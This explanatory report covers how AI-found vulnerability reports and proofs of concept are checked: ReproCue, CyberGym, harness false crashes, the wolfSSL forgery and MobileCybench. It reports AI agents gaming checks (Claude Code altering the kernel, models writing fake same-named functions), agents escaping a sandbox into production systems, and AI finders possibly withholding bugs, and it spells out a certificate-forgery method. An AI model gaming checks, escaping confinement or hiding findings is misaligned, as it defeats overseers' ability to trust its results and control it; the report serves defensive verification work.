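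A kernel PoC is usually a small program, because programs use the kernel by making requests to it, such as a request to open a file. It may need a kernel with particular options enabled, a certain type of processor or an emulated device. Of the 100 reviews in the main experiment, 61 needed a non-default setup.

In one example, a developer's patch added hash functions to a list of cryptographic methods. Hash functions need no key, so the patch left the pointer to the key-setting routine empty. The AI review warned that existing code would call that routine anyway and crash. To trigger the crash, a tester has to write a BPF program, a small program that Linux runs inside the kernel after checking that it is safe. The tester also has to build the kernel with extra type information so that the BPF program can find the function it needs to call. Even a correct program won't compile for a kernel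 that lacks this information, and Linux will still reject a program that compiles but breaks its safety rules. An agent that does not know both requirements in advance can alternate between them until its budget runs out.

ReproCue learns such requirements from old bugs. Wu and colleagues collected 806 of them, and the system's agents managed to reproduce 317. For each part of the kernel, such as networking or file systems, an algorithm turns the successful attempts into a finite-state machine, which is a set of steps with rules for moving between them. The algorithm works as follows:

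1. It labels each action as analysing code, preparing the environment, writing the PoC or running it. An action that fits none of these, such as loading a BPF program, gets its own label.
2. It keeps the special steps that occur in at least two attempts.
3. When a step failed and later succeeded, it records which steps the agents went back to in between, what the error was and what fixed it.
4. It discards any of these records that occurred only once.

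The result for BPF adds two steps, loading the program and having the kernel check it. If the kernel rejects the program, the agents go back to writing the PoC. If the kernel lacks the type information, they go back to preparing the environment.

When ReproCue receives a new review, it selects the finite-state machine for the part of the kernel the review covers and uses two agents. One analyses the code, then writes and runs the proof of concept (PoC). The other builds the kernel and sets up the virtual machine, a simulated computer on which the kernel runs. Each agent receives only the notes for its current step, so the PoC agent does not have to read pages of build messages.

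A crash counts only if the kernel's version of AddressSanitizer reports an error, and both the error and the function calls leading to it match the review. Wu and colleagues also checked every match by hand. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, ReproCue crashed the kernel for 52 of the 100 reviews, and 49 of the crashes matched. An average attempt took 73 minutes and cost 21 cents. With Qwen-3.8-Flash, ReproCue produced 42 matches.

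| System | Reviews with a crash | Reviews with a matching crash |
|---|---|---|
| ReproCue | 52 | 49 |
| ReproCue with one agent instead of two | 42 | 20 |
| ReproCue without the finite-state machines | 19 | 14 |
| ReproCue without tools to change the environment | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 24 | 13 |
| K-Repro, an earlier AI system for kernel bugs | 13 | 10 |
| SyzDirect, a fuzzer that aims at chosen code | 27 | 9 |

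All the AI systems in the table used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Wu and colleagues had to rebuild K-Repro from its published description, so the original might do better. Two thirds of SyzDirect's crashes had nothing to do with the review, so it matters whether a crash matches the review. Claude Code produced eight of its 24 crashes by changing the kernel's source code or by using privileges that ordinary programs lack. Those crashes don't show whether the reported bug is real, and Wu and colleagues did not accept them as PoCs.

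The researchers sent the 49 PoCs to the Linux mailing lists. Maintainers replied to 35 and confirmed 34 of them, or 69.4% of those sent. They rejected one because it caused its crash by brute force. Sashiko's ordinary emails had a confirmation rate of 9.3%. The difference probably overstates the effect of adding a PoC, because the researchers sent only reports that ReproCue had reproduced, which are more likely to be correct anyway. Measuring the effect would require sending comparable reports with and without PoCs.

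The 51 reviews without a PoC may also be correct. ReproCue produced matching PoCs for only 64 of 100 kernel bugs that other people had already triggered. A maintainer who ignored every review without a PoC would therefore miss real bugs, particularly those that depend on special hardware or do not crash the kernel.

Maintainers also have to examine the program ReproCue writes and the kernel configuration it chooses. In one case, a patch could free memory that a running thread was still using, but only if an earlier operation failed. ReproCue triggered the bug by turning on a test feature that deliberately makes memory allocations fail. The bug is real, but outside a test it would occur only if an allocation failed on its own at the right moment.

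### What CyberGym measures

CyberGym, by Wang and colleagues, is the best-known test of how well AI agents build crashing inputs. It has 1,507 tasks across 188 projects, each based on a vulnerability that OSS-Fuzz found and developers later fixed. OSS-Fuzz checks once a day whether its saved inputs still crash each project. When an input no longer caused a crash, the researchers found the patch by searching that day's changes for the first one that made the crash disappear. They had a language model turn the developer's note on the patch into a description of the vulnerability, with a median length of 24 words.

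The benchmark has four levels of difficulty. Level 1 is the standard test.

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The source code from before the patch |
| 1 | The same code and the description of the vulnerability |
| 2 | All of this and the stack trace of a crash |
| 3 | All of this, the patch and the patched source code |

At level 1, the agent also gets a working copy of the program. It can submit an input, read the output and improve the input. The median project has 387,491 lines of code, and the median input that OSS-Fuzz found is 259 bytes long.

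An input that still crashes the patched program can also be useful, because it points to an incomplete patch or a different bug. Wang and colleagues count these cases separately. They ran the agents' inputs on the latest versions of the projects and found 15 previously unreported vulnerabilities.

Scores have risen quickly. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, the best combination of model and agent software reproduced 11.9% of the vulnerabilities. In the published version by Wang and colleagues, the best result was about 20%. The security company depthfirst's post *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026 and that several companies now claim more than 90%. Microsoft reported 88.45% for MDASH in May 2026, which leaves about 174 tasks unsolved.

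Some of the remaining failures come from the benchmark. In 82% of the cases where MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code, the description was vague and named no function or file. In other cases, MDASH built a sound input but formatted it for a different fuzzing tool than the one the task required. depthfirst found tasks where the description, patch and reference solution were inconsistent. It concludes that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill.

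Models may also have seen the bugs in their training data. Wang and colleagues compared each model's results on vulnerabilities from before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well on both, while GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% on the older ones to 5.6% on the newer ones. They saw no strong evidence that the models had memorised answers. But the newest vulnerability in the set became public by April 2025, so recent models may have seen every bug and its patch in training, and researchers can no longer make the same comparison for those models.

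Level 1 leaves much of a security team's work untested. The agent learns from the description that a bug exists and roughly where it is, so the test does not measure whether it can find an unknown bug. The agent does not have to write a harness, decide whether an attacker could reach the code in practice, or produce a patch. Wrong inputs do not lower its score, so an agent that makes many false claims can do as well as one that makes none. The benchmark also leaves out any vulnerability that a sanitizer cannot detect.

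Wang and colleagues tested reproduction instead of discovery because discovery was impractical to measure across so many tasks. Fuzzing researchers recommend 30 runs of 24 hours each to measure discovery fairly, because results depend so much on chance. Doing this for all 1,507 tasks would take more than a million hours. CyberGym-E2E, by Shi and colleagues from the same research group, now tests discovery, PoC creation and patching together in 920 tasks from 139 projects.

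Another successor, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, it uses 898 that developers have already patched. A model can be good at finding bugs but poor at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine but, according to Anthropic, turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with a later model, Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits.

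## When a rerun gives the wrong answer

Rerunning a crashing input can lead to a false acceptance, in which the program crashes but the report is wrong about the software, or a false rejection, in which the bug is real but the rerun doesn't reproduce it.

### Crashes that the harness causes

A harness calls a library's functions directly, so it can call them in ways that no real program does. For example, `crxDecodePlane`, an internal function in the camera-file library LibRaw, expects a pointer to a complete image record and uses the record without checking it. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a harness that instead passes the function a buffer of up to 2,048 arbitrary bytes. If the buffer is too small, the function reads past the end of the buffer and crashes. Anyone can repeat this crash on a clean machine, but no camera file can cause it if all of LibRaw's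 own code passes a proper record.

The mistake can be much harder to see. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for libaom, a video encoding library. One byte of the input chooses between two image formats, I420 and I444. Both store one plane of brightness values and two planes of colour values, but I420's colour planes are a quarter the size of I444's. The harness always reserves memory for I420. For a 64 by 64 pixel image, that is 4,096 bytes for brightness and 1,024 for each colour plane. When the input selects I444, the encoder expects 4,096 bytes in every plane and reads past the end of the two colour planes.

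The sanitizer's report lists six of libaom's own functions between the harness and the error, so the crash looks like a bug deep inside the library. PromeFuzz, an earlier AI system that writes harnesses, misclassified it as one. PromeFuzz uses a language model to judge each crash. The model had a correct summary of the rules for the function that the harness called, but the summary didn't include the rule about plane sizes, which was stated elsewhere.

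False crashes are a particular problem when an AI system writes the harness. Amusuo and colleagues tested OSS-Fuzz-Gen, Google's AI harness generator, on 1,555 functions. Its harnesses produced 4,835 crashes, and the researchers counted 70% of them as false. The system targets functions deep inside a program, so its harnesses often bypass checks the program would normally make first.

Lyu and colleagues compared their system, FuzzAgent, with three others on up to 20 libraries. Each system has a filter that discards crashes it attributes to the harness. The researchers then checked the remaining crashes by hand.

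| System | Crashes left after its own filter | Real library bugs | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94.4% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.7% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99.1% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20.3% |

The figures for the three rivals need some caution. Lyu and colleagues measured a precision of 0.3% for PromeFuzz, but *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites 89.7% for PromeFuzz with a different language model as its filter. Such rates evidently depend a great deal on the model, the libraries and who does the counting.

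Even a fairly accurate filter can pass on mostly false results when real bugs are rare. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), illustrates this with a test for a rare disease. Suppose one crash in 1,000 is a real library bug, and a filter keeps every real bug but also 5% of the false crashes. From 1,000 crashes it keeps one real bug and about 50 false ones, so about 98% of what it passes on is false. Dolan-Gavitt's remedy is to ask the language model for evidence and check it with ordinary code, but a crash from a faulty harness can pass such a check too.

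### How to check or replace a harness

FuzzAgent shortens the harness as far as it can while keeping the crash, then reruns it in a debugger and records the relevant values from the program's memory at the moment of the crash. In the libaom case, these values show the format was I444 and the planes were too small for it. The system then looks for the library's rules about those values and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If too much is unresolved, it collects more evidence before deciding.

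This addresses the main weakness that Lyu and colleagues found in PromeFuzz. They attribute 239 of its 315 false crashes to facts that are visible only while the program runs. FuzzAgent still let 26 false crashes through. In 12 cases it missed a documented rule, and in eight it drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence it had. The researchers also accepted the other six and dropped them only after hearing from the maintainers.

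Amusuo and colleagues added two steps to OSS-Fuzz-Gen. Before the tool writes a harness, an AI agent works out how to call the function correctly, including how to build its arguments and what to set up first. This step reduced crashes by only 2% to 8%. After a crash, another agent reads the code that calls the function and decides whether the crash could happen when the program starts normally. This step cut reported crashes by 57.3% to 61.3%, but that figure alone does not show how many of the discarded crashes were real bugs.

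Sheng and colleagues check the harness before fuzzing starts. Their system, QuartetFuzz, applies four rules:

1. The harness has no bugs of its own.
2. It calls the library's functions in a valid order and with valid arguments.
3. It uses the library's public functions where possible.
4. It tests code that matters for security.

An AI agent then writes inputs meant to make its own harness fail. The system found 81 crashes across 23 projects and attributed 44 of them to the harness. It reported the other 37, plus five bugs from later fuzzing. Developers fixed or confirmed 29 of these 42 reports, rejected two and had not decided on 11. Sheng and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 4.8%, which counts the 11 undecided reports as correct. The rate is 6.5% among the 31 reports that developers decided on.

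A more reliable fix is to use a harness that the finder did not write. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers supplied the harnesses, and Zhang, Park and colleagues explain that the teams' inputs had to trigger bugs through them. The recipient can reproduce some bugs without a harness. Lyu and colleagues found 21 bugs in libaom, and seven of them also appear when someone runs the library's bundled command-line programs with a crafted file or argument.

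Harnesses that maintainers already use can be wrong too, though much less often. Sheng and colleagues checked 586 of them from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects and reported faults in 53, and maintainers confirmed 45 of these faults. Fourteen of the 53 harnesses produced false crashes.

False crashes also make maintainers less willing to look at the next report. Sheng and colleagues wrote to 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working together on AI-written harnesses, and 58% never replied. Among those that replied, the main concern was the number of false reports they had received from earlier automated tools.

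### Altered code and altered checks

An AI agent can also pass a check by changing what the check tests. When asked to write a harness for a particular function, language models sometimes write a fake function with the same name. The harness compiles and calls the fake function, so fuzzing the harness doesn't test the real one. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) proposes rejecting any harness that defines a function with the target's name, but this doesn't prevent other ways of changing what the check tests.

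Agents have done something similar with PoCs. In the Linux experiment by Wu and colleagues, Claude Code produced crashes by altering the kernel or using kernel privileges. It may not have meant to deceive anyone, since its task was to produce a crash and these methods did so. A recipient who reran such a PoC on the agent's modified kernel would see the same crash.

The recipient can fix this by rebuilding the software from the commit named in the report, using the project's own build instructions, and running the PoC with only the privileges an attacker would have. If the bug needs an unusual configuration, the finder can list the changes for the recipient to read and apply to a clean copy.

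Zhang and colleagues use this kind of procedure when an AI agent adds their decoys to a project. The agent submits its changes to a separate service, which applies them to a clean copy that the agent cannot reach. The service rejects the submission if the source does not match the specified commit or the agent changed any file it did not declare. A team that receives PoCs with configuration changes could use the same method.

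### A real crash from a different bug

A genuine crash does not always support the report that came with it. In the three cases where the crash did not match the AI review, ReproCue had triggered a similar failure elsewhere in the code and misidentified it as the reported bug.

On 50 known bugs from syzbot, Google's automated kernel tester, ReproCue crashed the kernel 38 times, but four of those crashes came from the wrong fault. K-Repro, the earlier AI system, also produced 38 crashes, 15 of them from the wrong fault. Counting crashes alone would have given the two systems the same score.

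Wu and colleagues warn that their method of matching crashes to reports may accept a crash that merely looks similar, and may reject a valid PoC that reaches the same bug by another route. They say the matching still needs a person.

If a fixed version exists, running the PoC on it helps to show whether the crash comes from the reported bug or a different one. For a new bug, the recipient can temporarily add the missing check that the report describes. If the program still crashes in the same way, the report has probably identified the wrong cause. If the crash stops, that supports the report but does not prove it, because the added check may keep the program from reaching a different bug.

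### Real bugs that a rerun misses

Some crashes depend on what the program did earlier. A fuzzer usually sends many inputs to one running copy of a program, and an early input may leave something in memory that a later one needs to cause a crash. If the recipient starts a new copy to prevent contamination between runs and runs only the last input, the program won't crash.

The harness may have caused the leftover data, for example by failing to reset something. But real programs such as web servers also process many inputs without restarting, so the bug may be in the library. Under the formal version of QuartetFuzz's first rule, if every sequence of calls is harmless when run alone, the harness must not crash when it runs them one after another. A library bug that appears only on the second use would be classed as a harness error. To catch such bugs, a recipient can run the input several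 times in the same process, and a finder can save the inputs that came before the crash.

Using the wrong sanitizer can also hide a bug. Integer overflows were the most common kind of bug among FuzzAgent's 102 confirmed bugs, with 32 cases. An integer overflow occurs when the result of a calculation is too large for its type, and AddressSanitizer reports nothing unless the wrong number later causes a bad memory access. A recipient who sees no crash should therefore rerun the input with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer before rejecting the report.

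A rerun can miss a real vulnerability if the oracle excludes that kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues' server, for example, does not count a run that only exceeds its time limit. But many of the Java vulnerabilities in the AI Cyber Challenge made a program run for too long or use up its memory, and an attacker could use such a bug to disable a server. For these bugs, the report needs to give the time and memory limits, and the recipient has to measure the run against them.

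A rerun can also fail because the environment lacks something the bug needs, such as a kernel option, or because the software doesn't build. A failed build is not evidence against the report. Nourry and colleagues studied 968,922 OSS-Fuzz builds and found that about 9% failed, according to Lyu and colleagues. The finder can prevent much of this by sending the full build configuration, which the recipient can compare with their own before judging the report.

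A faulty harness can hide real bugs as well as produce false ones. One of the OpenSSL harnesses that Sheng and colleagues repaired called functions in the wrong order. Once they corrected the order, the harness exposed a bug that had been in OpenSSL's code for more than 25 years, a read past the end of a buffer.

Filters that remove false crashes can also remove real bugs. *CKGFuzzer* (2024) describes a system that classified 168 of 199 crashes as misuse of the library, a group in which it also puts unclear cases. Its developers checked a random 10% of the 168, about 17 crashes, by hand and found that all the sampled crashes were misuse. With a sample that small, as many as 16% of the 168, or about 27 crashes, could still be real bugs at the 95% confidence level. Sending the unclear cases to a person would lose fewer bugs but take more of that person's time.

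### The danger of running a PoC

A PoC that comes as a script is untrusted code. Anyone who followed the instructions in the fabricated curl report on their own computer would have run a stranger's code with access to their files, passwords and signing keys. An attacker could send a plausible report to get that access. Maintainers would be attractive targets because many people install the software they release.

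The recipient should run such a script in a virtual machine that holds no passwords or keys and has no connection to other networks. The virtual machine should have time and memory limits, and the recipient should delete it afterwards. A container gives weaker protection because it shares the host's kernel, so it is unsuitable for a kernel PoC, which might crash or take over the host. If the PoC needs a client and a server, both can run on a private network inside the isolated environment.

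Isolation can also fail. Zhang and colleagues mention a July 2026 incident in which AI agents in an internal evaluation escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is therefore worth reading a script before running it, even in a virtual machine.

A plain data file is safer because it contains no commands for the recipient's computer to run. Only the program under test reads it, and the recipient chooses how to run that program. The file can still do harm, since an input that corrupts memory may be able to make the program run an attacker's code. The recipient should therefore isolate the test program too, and should not open the file in ordinary software. A picture that exploits an image library could do damage as soon as a file manager previews it.

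Finders can often send a data file instead of a script. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams that used language models to create fuzzing inputs had the models write Python scripts that generated the inputs. A finder can run such a script on its own machine and send only the resulting file. This does not work for most kernel bugs, because their PoCs have to be programs.

### Bugs that nobody reports

A replay can test only the inputs that the finder submits. If an AI system finds ten vulnerabilities and reports three, all three may replay successfully, just as they would for a system that found only three. The recipient cannot tell whether a system missed a vulnerability or withheld it. Planting known bugs in the code, or having a second system search it, can show that a finder misses bugs. But a system that recognises the planted bugs could report all of them and still withhold a real one, and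 two systems can miss the same bug.

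## Checking vulnerabilities that do not crash the program

Many serious vulnerabilities never make a program fail. A website that gives a stranger administrator access keeps running normally, and AddressSanitizer reports nothing. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of bugs its models have found. About a quarter of the roughly 95 CVE records listed there in November involve neither a memory error nor a crash. The table gives some examples.

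| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Login bypass | Someone gets in without valid credentials. | In Rocket.Chat, a chat server, an attacker could gain administrator rights. |
| SQL injection | Text from a user changes what a database query does. | In Ghost, a publishing platform, a visitor without an account could read anything in the database. |
| Path traversal | A file name from a user leads out of the folder it should stay in. | In Joomla, a system for building websites, an attacker could make the server run other PHP files. |
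| Broken authorization | A valid user goes beyond their permissions. | In Gitea, which hosts source code, a key for one repository could expose data from others. |
| Certificate bypass | The program accepts false proof of identity. | In Botan, a cryptography library, an attacker could get around the certificate check completely. |

The share of such flaws in real software may well be higher. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, give four reasons why the bugs they describe are mostly memory errors, including that these are particularly easy to verify.

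AddressSanitizer can apply the same rules to every C program, but the rules for a login depend on what each user is allowed to do in that particular program. Someone has to write those rules as a test before a replay can confirm a vulnerability.

### Calls that an outsider should not control

Some rules are general enough to build into a tool. *Fuzzing Java with Jazzer* (2022), slides on a fuzzer for Java programs, takes AddressSanitizer as its model. Fuzzers are already good at reaching different parts of a program, so they need a way to detect dangerous behavior there. Jazzer's detectors watch for calls that are unsafe if an outsider controls them, such as a call that starts another program, searches a company directory or turns stored bytes back into Java objects. If the fuzzer's input can determine which program starts, one detector reports command injection. In 2022 this detector did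 not yet check the command's arguments, so it could miss cases where an attacker controlled only those.

Almost no software should let strangers choose which commands it runs, but which network connections are acceptable depends on the program. A social network such as Mastodon has to contact other servers, but it should not let a user direct those requests to machines on its own internal network, and only the people who run it know exactly which machines those are. According to Code Intelligence's *Class BugDetectors*, part of Jazzer's documentation, the tool by default reports every attempted connection as a finding, and developers can specify which connections they expect.

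### Planted secrets and second accounts

To test for path traversal, the recipient can put a long random string in a file outside the permitted folder, run the PoC and search the program's response for the string. If the string appears, the PoC has read the file. For SQL injection, the string can go in a database table that visitors aren't allowed to read. The recipient should choose a new string for each replay and keep it secret from the finder, since a PoC that already contained the string could print it. This test detects only leaks, so to check an injection that deletes or changes records, the recipient has to compare the database before and after the run.

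A test for broken authorization needs two accounts. The first user saves a private note containing the random string, and the PoC runs with the second user's credentials. If the PoC obtains the string, the second user has read the first user's data. The recipient should also check that an ordinary request from the second account fails. Otherwise, a note that the application shares with everyone by default would look like a vulnerability.

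### A forged certificate that wolfSSL accepted

When a browser or other client connects to a website, the site presents a certificate that ties its address to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate with its private key, and the client checks the signature with the CA's public key. Only someone with the CA's private key should be able to make a certificate that passes this check.

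wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, broke this rule. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* explains the flaw, CVE-2026-5194, which affected a common signature scheme called ECDSA. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The client computes a number e from a hash (a short digest) of the certificate's contents. It then calculates

(e/s)·G + (r/s)·Q,

where G is a fixed point on a curve and Q is the point that serves as the CA's public key. Multiplying a point by a number means adding the point to itself that many times, and the division is modular arithmetic. The client accepts the signature if the x-coordinate of the result equals r. The number e is the only part of this calculation that depends on what the certificate contains.

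wolfSSL chose the hashing step according to a field in the certificate and the signature check according to the CA's key, without making sure that the two belonged together. An attacker could name a different scheme, Ed25519, in the certificate. wolfSSL then skipped the hashing, and the ECDSA check treated e as 0, which leaves only (r/s)·Q. To forge a signature, the attacker picks any number k, sets r to the x-coordinate of k·Q and sets s to r/k. Now r/s equals k, so the client compares the x-coordinate of k·Q with itself. The forged signature works for a certificate with any contents, so an attacker who could redirect a victim's traffic could impersonate any website.

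wolfSSL does not crash at any point here. It just returns the wrong answer. A tester can therefore build a certificate without using the CA's private key, pass it to the library and count acceptance as a failure. A genuine certificate should still pass in the same setup.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affects builds that also include one of two other signature schemes. According to the official description, security could suffer if the CA's public key "is also known". This wording makes the flaw sound more limited than it is, because CAs publish those keys. Alpine Linux's *CVE-2026-5194* lists the affected versions as 3.12.0 and later, before 5.9.1, which contains the fix. Anthropic reported the flaw on 26 March 2026, and wolfSSL released the patch on 8 April.

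Another wolfSSL flaw, described in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-K8YY7WWS · wolfSSL*, needs a more careful test. It affects applications that ask the library to report each problem with a certificate and then continue. The PoC uses a certificate with a damaged signature and an issuer that is not authorized to issue certificates. wolfSSL reported the unauthorized issuer but then skipped the signature check, so the application received no error about the signature. Given the same certificate, OpenSSL reported both problems.

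However, OpenSSL also returned success in the end, because the test application had told it to ignore every error. The repaired wolfSSL returned success too. A test that counted acceptance as a failure would have flagged both of them along with the vulnerable wolfSSL. The PoC instead checks whether the library reports the bad signature, and uses OpenSSL's behaviour as a reference. Comparing libraries helps when no written rule defines the correct behaviour, although two libraries can differ for good reasons or share a mistake.

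This report comes with a script that downloads wolfSSL, builds it, runs the PoC and prints a verdict. The recipient has to read the test before trusting the verdict, as with a harness supplied by the finder.

People sometimes accept such a finding without running anything. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes a third wolfSSL flaw, in which a signature made of two zeros passes for any message. wolfSSL multiplies a point by the first zero, treats the x-coordinate of the result as 0, and compares that value with the second zero. Anthropic lists the finding as "not yet dynamically reproduced", but the outside security firm that reviewed it judged it real, and wolfSSL fixed it. The argument is short enough that an expert can check it by reading the code, but the result then depends on that expert's judgment.

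### Rules for 13 Android apps

In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote tests of this kind, called probes, for 13 open-source Android apps and measured how often AI agents could break the rules. For each probe, they named something the app must guarantee, worked out what would visibly change if the guarantee failed, and wrote a program to look for that change. They wrote 495 probes, including 81 general checks that apply to many apps, and kept the probes hidden from the agents.

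Home Assistant, which controls devices in the home, shows how a probe works. Its Android app sends the phone's location to a server, and the server can unlock the front door when the phone arrives home. No other app on the phone should be able to set that location. After an attack, the probe reads the location from the server and triggers if it differs from the value stored at the start.

One of the agents found that Home Assistant accepted location messages from any app on the phone. The agent wrote an app that sent a forged location, the server recorded it, and the probe triggered. Nobody had reported this vulnerability before, and it is now CVE-2026-54318. The probe could catch the attack because it checks only the result, which is the same however the location is changed. Tests based on known bugs, like those in CyberGym, can only be written after someone has found the bug.

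The researchers tested five agents in four settings. The attacker was either a malicious app on the victim's phone or a remote user with an ordinary account on the app's server. The agent received either only the finished app, with its code deliberately made hard to read, or the source code as well. Each agent had two hours to produce one attack and got two attempts at each task. The evaluator ran each attack on a fresh copy of the app and its server, and counted a task as a success if either attempt triggered a probe. The table shows the share of apps on which each agent succeeded and how many different vulnerabilities it used across all settings.

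| Agent | Malicious app, no source | Malicious app, with source | Remote user, no source | Remote user, with source | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.6-Sol | 53.8% | 53.8% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 14 |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 46.2% | 46.2% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 13 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 46.2% | 38.5% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 10 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 38.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 9 |
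| OpenCode with GLM-5.2 | 15.4% | 30.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 6 |

With source code, the overall success rate rose only from 28.8% to 32.8%, but the number of different vulnerabilities rose from 12 to 17. The agents with source code also had open internet access, so the code may not explain the whole difference. In four successful runs, for example, an agent read a public advisory about an ownCloud flaw known since 2023.

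The ranking of the agents is uncertain because there are only 13 apps and three vulnerabilities account for 57 of the 124 successful runs. The safety system of the Claude agents' provider also refused requests in 25.0% of runs with Opus 4.8 and 42.4% with Opus 5, which probably lowered those agents' scores.

Every success came from a probe written for the particular app. The general probes, which look for signs such as leaked planted secrets or a failed server, ran only in the malicious-app settings, and none triggered in the 80 successful runs there. A planted secret is useful only if the attack would reach it, and choosing where to put it takes knowledge of the app.

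Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tested the probes. When they ran an attack that did nothing, no probe triggered in any of the 25 combinations of app and attacker. This rules out probes that trigger on their own, but permitted behaviour could still trigger one. They also ran known working attacks on 24 vulnerabilities, and the probes caught 19. In four of the five misses, the attack had a real effect somewhere no probe checked. So if no probe triggers, the attack may have failed or the right probe may be missing.

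Building and running the benchmark revealed 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, and the agents' scored attacks used 18 of them. Maintainers have confirmed 12 of the 23 and patched seven of those 12. Six of the 23 have CVE numbers.

### An earlier test on web applications

In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (October 2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured how well agents could reproduce 80 known vulnerabilities in web software. Starting from the source code and a description of the flaw, an agent had to set up the application, locate the flaw and write a PoC that triggered it. The best combination, the agent OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 22.5% of the vulnerabilities within three attempts.

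In a separate task, the researchers told the agents exactly where the flaw was. The PoCs from the same combination ran without errors in 70.0% of cases but triggered the vulnerability in only 21.3%. A web PoC can send its requests, receive normal replies and finish without exploiting anything, and there is no sanitizer report to show whether the exploit worked. The agents had to write their own tests for success, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

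Success also varied by type of flaw. The best combination reproduced 63% of the prototype pollution cases, in which an attacker alters the template that JavaScript objects share, but none of the SQL injections. Judging by the percentages, there were only eight prototype pollution cases and 12 SQL injections. Much of the gap comes from differences in setup, because reproducing prototype pollution usually requires just a library, while reproducing SQL injection requires a working database and often a login. In another experiment with 12 SQL injections, the same agent and model triggered 67% when the researchers supplied a login token, 50% when the agent had to log in itself and 8% when it had no login information.

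The models in this study are now old, and the agents could not use a browser, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But agents still need a working login and a realistic setup, and so does a recipient who wants to replay a web PoC.

### The cost of deciding what to forbid

Once written, a probe takes little effort to rerun and can check many reports. Writing the probes took Zhang, Huang and colleagues about 30 hours per app, or roughly 390 hours for all 13, even with AI help. Someone also has to update them when the app changes. The researchers revised five of the 34 probes that had triggered, and one attack no longer counted after they made a probe stricter.

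The hard part is often deciding what the rule should be. Home Assistant had deliberately let other apps send it messages so that automation tools could request a location update. Under a rule against all outside messages, those tools would have counted as attackers. The researchers' test patch blocked every outside message, whereas Home Assistant's fix still lets other apps request an update but no longer lets them supply the location. An AI system can propose such a rule and write the probe. If it also wrote the attack, a triggered probe shows only that the attack broke a rule the system chose. A maintainer still has to decide whether the app should follow that rule.

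### Flaws that still lack a usable test

Some attacks work only if a person does something at the right moment. The fifth attack that the MobileCybench probes missed needs the victim to open what the attacker sent, and the automatic replay could not include that step. Even if a script imitated the click, a successful replay would not show whether a real person would have clicked.

Weak cryptography can leave a program's normal output unchanged. Anthropic's dashboard lists a case in which wolfSSL reused a nonce, a number that an encryption method must use only once. The encrypted data still decrypts correctly, so a tester has to think to compare the nonces.

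Anthropic has also reported that Claude can find flaws in the mathematics of cryptographic algorithms, not just in the code that implements them. Cryptographers would take such a flaw seriously if it cut the work of breaking a cipher from 2^128 steps to 2^100, but they would have to check the mathematics because nobody could carry out the attack to show that it works.

For other flaws, people do not agree on what the rule should be. Two people can watch the same replay of an administrator reading private messages on a company's chat server and disagree about whether it shows a vulnerability or a feature the company asked for.

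## How the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge scored findings, judgements and patches

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge counted a flaw as a vulnerability only if an input could crash the software through one of the organisers' harnesses, which avoided disputes about what a program should allow. The competition called this input a proof of vulnerability (PoV). Teams could also score by submitting patches, by judging bug reports written in the style of an automated code scanner, and by showing which of their submissions belonged together. Rerunning an input is enough to check a PoV but not the other submissions, so the organisers needed other ways to check those.

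### The 2025 final

Seven autonomous programs, which DARPA calls cyber reasoning systems, competed in the final. It began on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. DARPA set out the rules in its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). The teams lost access to their cloud accounts when the round opened, so nobody could step in if a system failed. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge ended in 2016. In that contest, autonomous systems found, exploited and patched flaws in simplified programs, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper on the system that won the 2025 final.

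The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java, in real projects such as curl, systemd and Wireshark. They wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on old bugs, so that a language model could not recall them from its training data. For one task they added a new protocol handler to curl, according to *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post on the curl lead developer's blog.

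There were 48 scored challenges. In 16 of them, a system had 12 hours to search a whole codebase. In the other 32, it received a set of changes to the code and had six hours to find vulnerabilities that the changes had introduced or exposed.

### How the points worked

The score for each challenge was

accuracy multiplier × (PoVs + patches + verdicts + bundles).

| Output | Full value |
|---|---|
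| PoV | 2 |
| Patch | 6 |
| Verdict on a scanner report | 1 |
| Bundle linking several outputs | up to 7, or negative if a link is wrong |

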